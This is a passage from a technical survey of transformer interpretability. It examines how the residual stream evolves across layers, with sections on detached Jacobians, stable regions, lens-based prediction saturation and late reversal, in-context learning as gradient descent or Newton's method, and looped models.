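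*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this kind of freezing to whole models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. It holds the nonlinear parts at the values they take for one input. The resulting "detached Jacobian" reproduced the output embedding with a relative error of about one in a million, while the ordinary Jacobian did not.

The model is still nonlinear, because a different text gives different frozen values and therefore a different matrix. A matrix that takes a given input vector $x$ to its output $y$ is also easy to construct, since $y x^{\top}/\lVert x\rVert^2$ does so for any nonzero $x$. The detached Jacobian is useful because it comes from the model's own weights and activations, so researchers can use it to trace which parts of the input contribute to the output.

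The detached Jacobian of Llama 3.2 3B has a stable rank (another count of dominant directions) of about 1 to 3, which Fernando and Guitchounts cite as strong evidence for the narrowing they found. They also point out that detached Jacobians can't measure sensitivity to disturbances. The agreement is suggestive but not a replication, because the two matrices can differ as much as the 3 and the 6 above.

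Razzhigaev and colleagues' finding that adjacent layers are related almost linearly is a different claim, because one matrix has to fit many texts. Each layer carries most of the previous state forward, so a linear map can fit well and still miss everything the layer computes. For example, if a layer takes $h$ to $h + 0.1|h|$ and $h$ is normally distributed around zero, the best straight line explains 99.6% of the variance. But its slope is exactly 1, so it captures none of the layer's contribution except a constant. Fernando and Guitchounts note that in another study, linear maps fitted between layers explained only about 62% of the output of deeper layers.

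### Large disturbances and stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak and colleagues (2024) moved the state in a straight line from one prompt's vector to another's and recorded the output. The output hardly changed over some stretches, which they call stable regions, and changed abruptly between them. In a linear model it would have changed steadily along the way. The regions became more distinct with training and in larger models, and states in the same region led to similar next-token predictions. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described similar "activation plateaus" in GPT-2.

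A Jacobian measured inside such a region does not reveal the boundary. If the output stays constant over 80% of the line, all the change must happen in the remaining 20%, where the average slope is five times that of the whole line. Farid mentions a related finding by Storm and colleagues in fully connected image classifiers, where ridges of large finite-time Lyapunov exponents separate the classes.

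Stable regions resemble basins of attraction, but a constant output doesn't imply that the states converge. If one of two tokens leads the other by 10 logits, its probability is 99.995%, and increasing the lead to 12 raises it only to 99.999%, so different final states can give nearly the same prediction. To test for attraction, researchers would have to measure whether the distance between the states shrinks from layer to layer.

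### Teleporting the residual stream

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) came closer to such a test with a method they call teleporting. They found the two directions along which the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B varies most across texts and layers, and laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane those directions define. While the model processed a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", they replaced its state at one layer with a point from the grid. They then followed the state through the next 12 sublayers, or six layers, and compared its path with the undisturbed one.

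With layers numbered from 0 to 31, the paths recovered best after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23. After replacements at layer 0, they varied widely and often ended far from the undisturbed path, and replacements at layer 31 gave even worse results. These results suggest that recovery is strongest in the middle of the network, since only layer 7 of the best three is a lower layer. However, the abstract reports "attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers", and the discussion says that self-correction is most robust there.

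That would fit the 2026 Jacobians, in which Llama's middle layers have the fewest expanding directions, with only 17–30% of their eigenvalues above 1 in magnitude. The agreement is loose, since eigenvalues do not determine short-term growth and the grid points represent disturbances that are far from small. The result at layer 31 may also be poor simply because a state replaced at the last layer has no later layers in which to recover.

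Each replacement moved the state within the plane and also set the other 4,094 directions to their average over all texts and layers, which deleted most of what distinguishes this prompt from any other. Different prompts follow similar paths in this plane, so a replaced state could return to the undisturbed path in these two dimensions by joining the common path, even if the model never recovered the deleted information.

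A state can recover even if the layers don't contract towards an attractor. Attention can copy information back from earlier tokens if their vectors are intact, and specific later components can compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the model may respond differently to subtler changes than to teleporting, and suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from another text. A swap would be a much clearer test. If text B's state replaces text A's at one layer, a self-correcting model should return to A's path, measured in all 4,096 dimensions, and predict A's next token.

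## When does the next-token prediction settle, and when is it reversed late?

A lens converts one token's vector at each layer into a next-token prediction. The top prediction often stops changing before the last layer, even though the vector keeps moving. Sometimes one prediction stays on top for several layers, but another replaces it near the end. How much we can learn about the model from either pattern depends on how reliable the lens is in the middle layers.

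### First appearance and saturation

Suppose a model with eight layers completes "The opposite of hot is", and a lens gives these rankings (the example is invented):

| Layer | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | a | of |
| 2 | the | cold | a |
| 3 | cold | the | warm |
| 4 | warm | cold | the |
| 5 | cold | warm | the |
| 6 | cold | the | warm |
| 7 | cold | warm | the |
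| 8 | cold | warm | icy |

The final prediction, "cold", first becomes the top token at layer 3. Another token replaces it at layer 4, but "cold" returns to the top at layer 5 and stays there. Layer 5 is therefore the saturation layer, after which the top token no longer changes. Geva and colleagues introduced this definition in 2022. A token's first appearance at the top can come before saturation but never after it, so studies that use first appearance make predictions look settled sooner.

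If "warm" had overtaken "cold" at layer 8, after "cold" had led for three layers, that would have been a late reversal. The two cases look identical at layer 7, so researchers can identify a saturation layer only after the model has run all its layers.

### What a lens can and cannot show

The logit lens misses a prediction when a middle layer represents it in different directions from the last layer. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21, but their tuned lens produced interpretable predictions at earlier layers.

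The tuned lens has the opposite weakness. Suppose a state contains only the current token, "New". The lens can learn that the model usually predicts "York" after "New", and will then output "York" even if only later layers make that connection. Its training discourages it from adding facts that the model lacks, but it can still add facts that only later layers supply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that the tuned lens skips over intermediate computation more than the logit lens does.

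The choice of lens can move the apparent onset of a prediction by many layers. In one example from *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a model completes a phrase about the best of times with "worst". The components that produce this word become legible at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but at layer 3 with the tuned lens. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may also rely on information that never appears as a top token, which a token ranking would miss.

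Activation patching avoids these problems. Researchers replace the state at one layer with the state from another run, let the remaining layers finish, and look at the model's actual output. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) took the state at the answer position while Pythia 6.9B was judging sentiment, and inserted it at the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when they replaced the state in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it in later layers.

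The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers above everything else. The two depths also agreed in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, but not in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral", which was not a permitted answer, ranked near the top in the middle layers. The experiment supports tuned-lens readings around the middle of three models, for choices among a few answers, but does not test the lens's readings in the first layers.

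### Do the lower places settle in order?

The lower places in the ranking can still change after the top token has settled. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extended the definition of saturation to these places. In the invented table, second place settles at layer 7, while third place still changes in the last layer and so never saturates.

One study applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and kept only the tokens whose top-ranked prediction settled within the first 85% of the layers. On average, the top-ranked prediction settled first, then the second-ranked, and so on down to the fifth. The order was the same in ViT-L/16, an image classifier, and for the top three predictions in Whisper, a speech recognition model.

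The saturation layers only tend to follow this order. Agreement with the order is scored from -1 to 1, with ties counted as out of order. GPT-2 XL averaged 0.187, meaning about 59% of pairs were in order. An untrained GPT-2 XL averaged 0.082, or about 54%. Both scores were significantly higher than for randomly shuffled saturation layers.

Much of the order follows from the definition. When a single token climbs to first place, the previous leader drops to second, so second place changes too. Second place can settle before first only if one token rises above it and another falls below it in the same layer, as when "icy, warm, cold" becomes "cold, warm, icy". Shuffling removes this constraint along with any order the model has learned, so scoring better than the shuffled data doesn't establish a learned mechanism. The result from the untrained model also suggests that training is not the main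 cause.

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model performs a series of separate tasks, first determining the top token, then the second, and so on. A simple classifier could predict from a state which token rank the model was determining, with 91% accuracy in GPT-2 XL (chance was 20%) and 86% in the untrained model (chance was 33%).

They also tried to trigger the switch between tasks. They took two positions in a text with the same final prediction but saturation layers at least ten layers apart, and copied a state from one into the other. If the state came from the saturation layer or later, the prediction often settled at the layer where they inserted it. States from before saturation almost never had this effect. However, the researchers measured the outcome with the logit lens, and a state from the saturation layer or later already ranks the shared token first. The same result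 could therefore occur without a switch, as long as later layers keep that token first.

A token's rank can change suddenly even when the state changes gradually. If one token's lead over another goes from -0.3 to -0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 over four successive layers, the ranking flips in a single layer although the lead grows evenly. This weakens the argument that sharp transitions are evidence against gradual refinement.

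Lower-ranked predictions contain useful information. When GPT-2 XL's top prediction was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if that choice had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it was still changing in the last layer.

### Frequent tokens first

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens on Wikipedia text to study predictions before they settle. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% of final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these first-layer predictions, and the rate was similar in Llama 3 8B. Elsewhere the paper gives a range of 60–80% for early predictions. When the first layer's top token was a rare one, later layers changed it almost every time.

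Gupta and colleagues describe the model's predictions as "guess-then-refine". In their account, early layers have little context available and predict common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit. But the common tokens could come from the tuned lens rather than the model. If a state contained no information about the next token, the best output for a tuned lens would be the model's average prediction, which ranks common tokens first. The logit lens ranks mostly rare tokens at the top in the same layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its known failure there.

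They offer several arguments that the tuned lens does not cause the early dominance of frequent tokens. One is that the lens's average probability for each token matches the final layer's. This is weak evidence, because a lens trained to match the final layer should reproduce those averages whatever the state contains. Another is that frequent tokens dominate only in early layers, although the lens is trained the same way at every layer. But later states contain more information, so the lens can rely less on averages there.

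For their best control, they trained a new lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. This is weaker evidence if they reduced the loss only at positions where the model predicts "the", because the lens could still learn to favour the word from the many positions where the model gives it some probability but predicts something else. It is safer to conclude that the first layers contain little usable information about the next token beyond what common patterns of text provide.

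### Do harder tokens need more depth?

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer at which each final prediction first became the top-ranked token. In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, this was around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words still came first when they used the last layer at which a token became top-ranked, which is closer to saturation.

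A default guess could produce the same pattern. For example, a lens might output "the" for every prompt through layer 20 and the model's final prediction from layer 21 on. A final prediction of "the" would then appear and saturate at layer 1, and any other token would do so at layer 21, even if the model processed both kinds of token in the same way.

Multi-token facts are harder to explain this way. When Pythia 6.9B correctly completed a fact with a three-token answer, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The model can use the earlier tokens to predict the later ones, as when "City" follows "New York". Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier predictions require fewer layers.

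This seems to conflict with Csordás and colleagues' finding that the depth of processing does not grow with a problem's difficulty or number of steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise found about the same effective depth for everyday language understanding, grade-school maths and competition maths. Models trained to reason at length had no greater effective depth than their base models.

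Gupta and colleagues measure when a token reaches the top of the ranking at one position, while the depth score of Csordás and colleagues measures how much each layer influences what later layers compute for later tokens. A layer can still affect the computation for later tokens after the current prediction has settled. The comparisons also differ, because "the" and a rare noun differ in predictability, while one-step and four-step problems differ in how many results the model has to combine. An easy token can therefore reach the top of the ranking in an early layer without the model using less of its depth. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through every layer.

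### When late layers overturn a prediction

Late reversal is best known from prompts with misleading examples. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) described a failure they called overthinking, in which late-layer attention heads copy a wrong label from the examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested a more extreme case by giving six models eight examples, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models answered correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced.

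In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for about 100% of these test items at layers 9 to 11, and for none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it. Accuracy also fell to 49% with balanced labels, so misleading examples were not the only cause of the drop. Since "dog" was the right answer for every item in this measure, a lens that favoured "dog" at layers 9 to 11 regardless of the prompt would also score 100%. Liu argues that using the same lens in both conditions controls for such a bias. This makes the comparison between the conditions fair, but it doesn't show that the middle layers contain the right answer. Testing the same layers on descriptions of cats would help to determine whether they do.

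Liu also replaced activations with those from a matching prompt with correct labels. In Llama, replacing layers 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15 together restored 89% of the lost probability, while the best single layer restored only 6.7%. Layers 7, 9 and 10 come before the reversal. In Pythia 1B, replacing layers 7, 10 and 11 restored 98%. These experiments show that the misleading labels act through several layers, some of them in the middle of the network, but not that a finished answer existed at layer 11 and was discarded by later layers.

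The evidence from character counting is weaker still. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The models' accuracy was close to chance, yet in most layers a linear classifier could read the right count from the state at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy. The classifier was less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

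Measured with the logit lens, the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong count and the right one widened in the last layers. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the last layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points to the gap, and its MLP added another 8. Datta and colleagues call this suppression of the right answer. But the gap also widens if the model becomes more confident. If the two probabilities rise from 2% and 1% to 60% and 30%, the gap grows from 1 to 30 points, though the wrong count is still twice as likely as the right one. The measurements don't show that the right count ever ranked first, so this may not be a reversal.

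*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) applied the logit lens to incorrect runs and found that late layers of the largest models gave the wrong token 11.5 times the probability of the right one. Patching in the state from a correct run at any single layer did not identify a localized cause.

In the clearest case of late reversal, the reversal is correct. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct to complete 2,500 prompts with one word while avoiding the obvious one, such as "Paris" for "The capital of France is". When the forbidden word would have had a probability of at least 80% without the instruction, the model still used it in 44% of samples.

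Rana numbers the 28 layers from 0 to 27. According to the logit lens, the forbidden word had almost no probability until layer 21. Its average probability then peaked around layer 25 and fell when the model obeyed the instruction, but kept rising when the model disobeyed. Among the prompts with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, its final probability averaged 0.22 in the cases where the model obeyed and 0.86 in those where it disobeyed. Without the instruction, it was about 0.93 in both groups.

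Patching supports this account without relying on a lens. In 125 successful cases, Rana replaced the state at the answer position with the state from a run without the instruction. Replacing it after layer 24 or 25 raised the forbidden word's probability by only 0.02 to 0.07. The increase was 0.24 after layer 26 and 0.38 after layer 27, which is the instruction's full effect because no layers remain. So the last two layers still suppressed the word when the state after layer 25 came from a run without the instruction, because attention could still access the instruction at earlier positions.

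In the successes with the strongest pull toward the forbidden word, the last layer raised that word's logit but raised other words' logits more. Its MLP added 9.7 to the forbidden word's logit on average, and its attention block subtracted 1.2.

### Reversal and steady convergence

These reversals come from prompts in which a likely answer conflicts with an instruction, a set of examples or a count. On ordinary Wikipedia text, Gupta and colleagues found that the deeper the layer, the smaller the share of its predictions that later layers overturn. The reversals therefore show that layers don't always bring the prediction closer to its final value, but not that late layers usually change the answer.

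They are still compatible with stable layers. The earlier toy rule, which moves $h$ halfway to a target at each layer, produces a late reversal if the target is 1 for five layers and -1 for the last two. Starting from 0, $h$ goes through

$$0.5,\; 0.75,\; 0.875,\; 0.938,\; 0.969,\; -0.016,\; -0.508$$

If a positive value means "yes", the prediction is "yes" for five layers and "no" for the last two. Just before the reversal, the steps had shrunk from 0.5 to 0.03, and $h$ seemed to have almost converged. When the layers differ, neither a steady top token nor shrinking steps guarantees that the prediction is final, because the next layer may have a different target.

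## Do the layers carry out the steps of an optimization algorithm?

If each layer carried out the next step of the same optimization algorithm, the layers would bring the model steadily closer to an answer. Researchers have studied this idea in in-context learning, where a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The usual candidate for the algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a set of weights slightly in the direction that most reduces an error. Gradient descent also trains the model itself, so Farid describes in-context learning as the fast clock of depth imitating the slow clock of training. In-context gradient descent would reduce the error on the prompt's examples, whereas ResNet blocks tend to reduce the training loss.

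*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) studies in-context learning with a linear regression task. Each prompt contains example pairs of an input $x_i$ and an output $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, followed by a query $x_q$ whose output the model has to predict. Every prompt has new random weights $w$, so the model can't memorize them during training and has to infer them from the examples.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

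Suppose the current guess for the weights is $w$, and $r_i = y_i - w \cdot x_i$ is the error that remains on example $i$. Gradient descent on half the sum of the squared errors, with step size $\eta$, changes the guess to

$$w' = w + \eta \sum_j r_j x_j$$

The errors and the prediction $p$ for the query then become

$$r_i' = r_i - \eta \sum_j r_j\,(x_j \cdot x_i), \qquad p' = p + \eta \sum_j r_j\,(x_j \cdot x_q)$$

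Neither formula contains $w$. Each is a sum over the examples, weighted by the dot product of two inputs, and attention computes sums of this kind. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single layer of linear attention can therefore perform a complete step. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, which normally turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1.

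In this construction, each example's token holds its input and error, $(x_i, r_i)$, and the query's token holds its input and negated prediction, $(x_q, -p)$. The layer compares tokens by their inputs alone and adds $-\eta$ times the weighted sum of errors to each token's second part. This updates the errors and the prediction together. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) also builds a gradient step from ordinary transformer layers, but its construction needs several layers per step.

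A weight of 2 fits the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the correct prediction for a query of 3 is 6. If the weight starts at 0, the errors are 2 and 4. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises the weight by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.

| Layers applied | First example | Second example | Query | Implied weight | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, -3) | 1 | 3 |
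| 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, -4.5) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, -5.25) | 1.75 | 5.25 |

Each layer multiplies the error by 1 - 0.1 × (1² + 2²) = 0.5. This is the earlier toy rule that moves halfway to a target, except that the target now comes from the prompt. If all layers share these weights, they form an autonomous system, and the prompt determines both its fixed point and whether it converges. With the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8), the factor is 1 - 0.1 × (2² + 4²) = -1, so the implied weight alternates between 0 and 4 forever.

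As with the toy rule, later layers partly make up for a missing step, but they don't correct every disturbance. If someone adds 1 to the query's second number, the added 1 persists through all later layers, because those layers' updates depend only on the query's input and the examples.

### What trained models learn

Suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, 2023) and Fu, Chen and colleagues (*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, 2023) also trained models on regression prompts and compared them with known algorithms. The main experiments all used random, noise-free data.

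| Study | Trained model | Prompt | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues | 1 to 5 layers of linear attention | 10 examples, 10 numbers per input | Predictions, their sensitivity to the query, and weights |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Up to 16 ordinary layers, 512 numbers per token | 40 examples, 8 numbers per input | Predictions and the regression weights they imply |
| Ahn and colleagues | 3 layers of linear attention | 20 examples, 5 numbers per input | Weights |
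| Fu and colleagues | GPT-2 architecture with 12 layers and softmax | Up to 40 examples, 20 numbers per input | Prediction errors after each layer |

The closest match to an optimization step is for a single layer of linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues found that its predictions on 10,000 new tasks nearly matched those of one gradient descent step whose size they had tuned. The trained weights also agreed with weights constructed to carry out that step. After a correction for scale, a layer that used the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either.

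Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent. They were matched more closely by a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step so that the error shrinks more evenly in all directions. Matching a model with five separate layers required fitting a step size and a second parameter for each layer, ten numbers in all. Averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the loss, so the evidence that the five-layer model implements GD++ comes from its predictions, not its weights.

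Ahn and colleagues study a related improvement called preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix $A_l$ before each step:

$$w_{l+1} = w_l - A_l \nabla L(w_l)$$

Suppose one number in the input has a variance of 1 and another has 0.0625, values that also occur in their data. With many examples and a loss averaged over them, a plain gradient step of size 1 removes all the error in the first weight but only about 6% of the error in the second. Multiplying the second part of the gradient by 16 removes both errors in one step. More generally, the best matrix to multiply the gradient by is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix.

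Ahn and colleagues prove that the best weights for a single linear layer perform one step of preconditioned gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) also proves that one gradient step is optimal for such a layer. In the three-layer experiment, the learned matrices approached a multiple of the inverse covariance rather than the identity matrix, which plain gradient descent would require. However, Ahn and colleagues fixed most of the entries in the attention matrices in advance, and any model of the resulting form performs preconditioned gradient descent, so training could only determine the preconditioner.

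Fu and colleagues found much faster convergence in an ordinary softmax transformer. They compared it with iterative Newton's method, which improves an estimate of the inverse matrix needed to solve the regression exactly. When inputs are single numbers, that matrix is just $S = \sum_i x_i^2$, and the method improves an estimate $m$ of $1/S$:

$$m_{k+1} = 2m_k - S m_k^2, \qquad w_k = m_k \sum_i x_i y_i$$

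In the worked example, $S = 5$ and $m$ starts at 0.1, which gives implied weights of 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Each iteration squares the relative error instead of halving it, so the error falls from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.004.

The researchers kept the model fixed and trained a new linear readout for each layer to get a prediction from it. Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer was equivalent to about three more Newton iterations, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The model also worked on inputs that varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others. On these inputs it matched 21 Newton iterations, whereas gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to do as well. The directions changed from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could have evened out the variation.

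Another fast method, BFGS, progressed at a similar rate, so Fu and colleagues don't conclude that the model runs Newton's method specifically. They prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers, but the trained model can't be using that construction, because 21 iterations would take 29 layers and it has 12. GD++ and Newton's method may also be more alike than their names suggest, since Fu and colleagues cite a later result that a variant of gradient descent can reach similar rates by approximating the inverse implicitly.

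*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that transformers with linear attention and ReLU layers can also approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, a standard classification method. Again, this shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't establish whether training finds them.

Akyürek and colleagues compared whole models of different depths. One-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, which favours small weights, and those with eight or more matched the exact least-squares solution. These results don't show that a deep model passes through the same sequence from layer to layer.

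A small neural network could recover the sum $\sum_i x_i y_i$ from a trained model's hidden states by about layer 7, and the least-squares weights by about layer 12. Both gradient descent and an exact solution use that sum, so this order is evidence that the model performs a regression calculation but does not identify which method it uses.

### Looped models trained to take several steps

Repeating one layer is a natural way to run an iterative algorithm. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, analyse linear attention with the same weights in each of $L$ passes. They prove that, with the best weights, the model performs $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioner close to the inverse covariance. They also prove, for a more restricted case, that idealized training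 gets close to these weights. As in the work of Ahn and colleagues, only part of the attention matrices is trainable.

The theorem about the best weights requires very long prompts. With $n$ examples and $d$ numbers per input, its condition is

$$\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt{n}} \le \frac{1}{2^{2L}}$$

For five numbers per input and three passes, that means about 1.5 billion examples. The theorem's upper bound on the loss also grows with the number of passes, even though more steps should help. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that this guarantee is no better than the one for a single gradient step, and proves a stronger result in which two or more passes do better than one layer. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that looped linear attention can run many steps with far fewer examples if the inputs vary by similar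 amounts in all directions, so the need for long prompts comes from the first proof rather than from looped models themselves.

### Attention as descent on an energy

In the regression studies, the layers reduce an error on the examples. A different proposal is that attention reduces an energy, a single number that depends on the token's own vector. In 2020, Ramsauer and colleagues connected attention to Hopfield networks, which store patterns and recover the nearest one from a damaged copy. For stored patterns $k_i$ and a state $q$, the energy is, up to a constant,

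$$E(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert q \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_i e^{\beta\, k_i \cdot q}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the closest pattern dominates. A gradient step of size 1 on this energy replaces $q$ with an average of the patterns, weighted by the softmax of $\beta\,k_i \cdot q$. That is softmax attention in which the keys also serve as values.

If the patterns are 1 and -1 and $\beta = 2$, repeated attention updates move a state of 0.5 to 0.76, then 0.91, then 0.95, and it settles near 0.96. But a transformer adds the attention output to the state instead of replacing it. With this residual connection, the same rule moves 0.5 to 1.26, 2.25 and 3.25, and there is no longer a fixed point near 0.96. The residual version still follows the gradient of a different energy, without the first term, if the matrix that produces the output is proportional to the one that sets the attention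 weights. Ordinary transformers learn these matrices separately, so their layers need not reduce any such energy.

If an update is the gradient of an energy, its Jacobian is symmetric. In 2026, Fernando and Guitchounts measured the Jacobians of the updates in Llama 3.1 8B and found them far from symmetric. This is some evidence against plain gradient steps on an energy of a single token's vector, though the measurements left out attention to context. It is not evidence against gradient descent on regression weights, because the first layer in the worked example subtracts the query's first number from its second, which also gives its update an asymmetric Jacobian.

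A designer can also derive the layers from an objective, an approach known as unrolling. In CRATE, which Yu, Buchanan and colleagues introduced in 2023, the objective rewards token vectors that are sparse (mostly zeros), lie close to a few learned subspaces, and stay spread out overall. An attention-like block takes an approximate gradient step that compresses the vectors towards the subspaces, and a second block makes them sparser. In trained image models, the researchers found that compression and sparsity improved at most layers. Each layer learns its own subspaces, so the objective can change from layer to layer.

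CRATE's layers were designed to improve an objective, and after training they mostly did. The Hopfield result is an identity that holds under certain conditions on the weights. Only the regression experiments tested trained attention layers for an algorithm, and their evidence from the weights is strongest for a single layer.

### Do language models learn from prompts in this way?

The regression setting differs from language modeling in several ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it deliberately removes the meaning of language. The models in these experiments were trained only on regression prompts, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning while training on ordinary text. In the construction, each token contains both an input and its output, which would be separate tokens in text.

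Von Oswald and colleagues address some of these differences. When they gave a two-layer model inputs and outputs as separate tokens, its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that it copied each input-output pair into a single token. The model then performed as well as one step of gradient descent, rather than two. Placing MLP blocks before the attention layer let a model learn curves such as sine waves by applying linear regression to the features the MLP computes. With small changes to the architecture, models with softmax and layer normalization still matched gradient descent, but less closely. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

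Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested a real language model, LLaMA 7B. They gave it up to eight examples from each of four text-classification datasets, either in the prompt or as training data for gradient descent. For gradient descent, they updated either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer, then tested the model without examples in the prompt. The two methods produced clearly different predictions, even among the ten most likely tokens. Training on eight examples reached accuracies of 36–49%. Training on 512 reached 65–75%, about what prompting achieved with far fewer.

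This is good evidence against the 2023 suggestion by Dai and colleagues that putting examples in a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning the model on them. It is weaker evidence against the idea that layers run gradient descent internally. In the worked example, the quantity that changes is a small implied weight, not any of the model's own parameters. Shen and colleagues tried value matrices because earlier work pointed to them, and acknowledge that they couldn't search all possible internal models. LLaMA 7B is also an early model, so the result may not hold for current ones.

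They also argue that gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas LLaMA's predictions changed considerably when the researchers rearranged the prompt, more than those of gradient descent variants that process examples one at a time. But language models use causal attention, in which a token can't receive information from later ones, and this makes even the constructed layers sensitive to order. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 2), which no single weight fits, a query of 3 and the same step size of 0.1, two causal layers predict 2.82 in this order and 2.94 in the other. Sensitivity to order therefore rules out exact gradient descent on the whole set, but not layers that approximate it.

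Shen and colleagues also object that the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, while the real ones are far less sparse. But the number of zeros depends on the coordinates. If the model stored the inputs along rotated directions, the same algorithm could use matrices with hardly any zeros.

Similar predictions don't prove that two systems use the same algorithm either. In the worked example, gradient descent reaches a weight of 1 after one step and 1.5 after two, while Newton's method starts at 1 and reaches 1.5 after one iteration, so those two weights fit either method. Once a model has solved a regression exactly, it gives the same answer as every other method that does. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that ordinary least squares counts as an in-context learner for linear models, because the definition refers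 only to inputs and outputs. Liu's prompts in which every example had the label "cat" are ambiguous in the same way. Both gradient descent on those labels and an attention head that copies labels would lead a model to answer "cat" for a dog.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that models trained to predict the next token necessarily adapt to their context, whatever their architecture. If this is right, we should expect predictions to improve with more examples, and we can learn little from that improvement about how the layers produce them.

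The gradient-descent account predicts that the vector at each example contains the error remaining on that example, and that this error shrinks from layer to layer. Changing the error should alter the next update to the query in proportion to the similarity between the example's input and the query's. Shen and colleagues compared outputs and counted near-zero weights in LLaMA, but neither test can detect such errors in the residual stream.

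## What happens when the same layers are applied again and again?

Unlike an ordinary transformer, a looped transformer can always make another pass through its layers. Researchers can therefore run more passes to test whether its residual stream settles in the long run.

### From shared weights to looped language models

The Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2019, repeats the same layers instead of stacking different ones. ALBERT, a language model that Lan and colleagues published in 2020, also shares weights across layers, which leaves fewer parameters to store. In 2019, Bai, Kolter and Koltun went further with deep equilibrium models, which compute their output from a fixed point of the repeated block:

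$$z^* = F(z^*; x)$$

Here $F$ is one pass through the block and $x$ is the input. The equation doesn't include the number of passes, so a numerical solver can look for $z^*$ directly.

Training doesn't need the path to $z^*$ either. If $F(z; x) = 0.5z + x$, the fixed point is $2x$, so raising $x$ by 1 raises the fixed point by 2. Following the same change through the passes gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which also adds up to 2. For a full model with weights $\theta$, the corresponding formula is

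$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of one pass at the fixed point.

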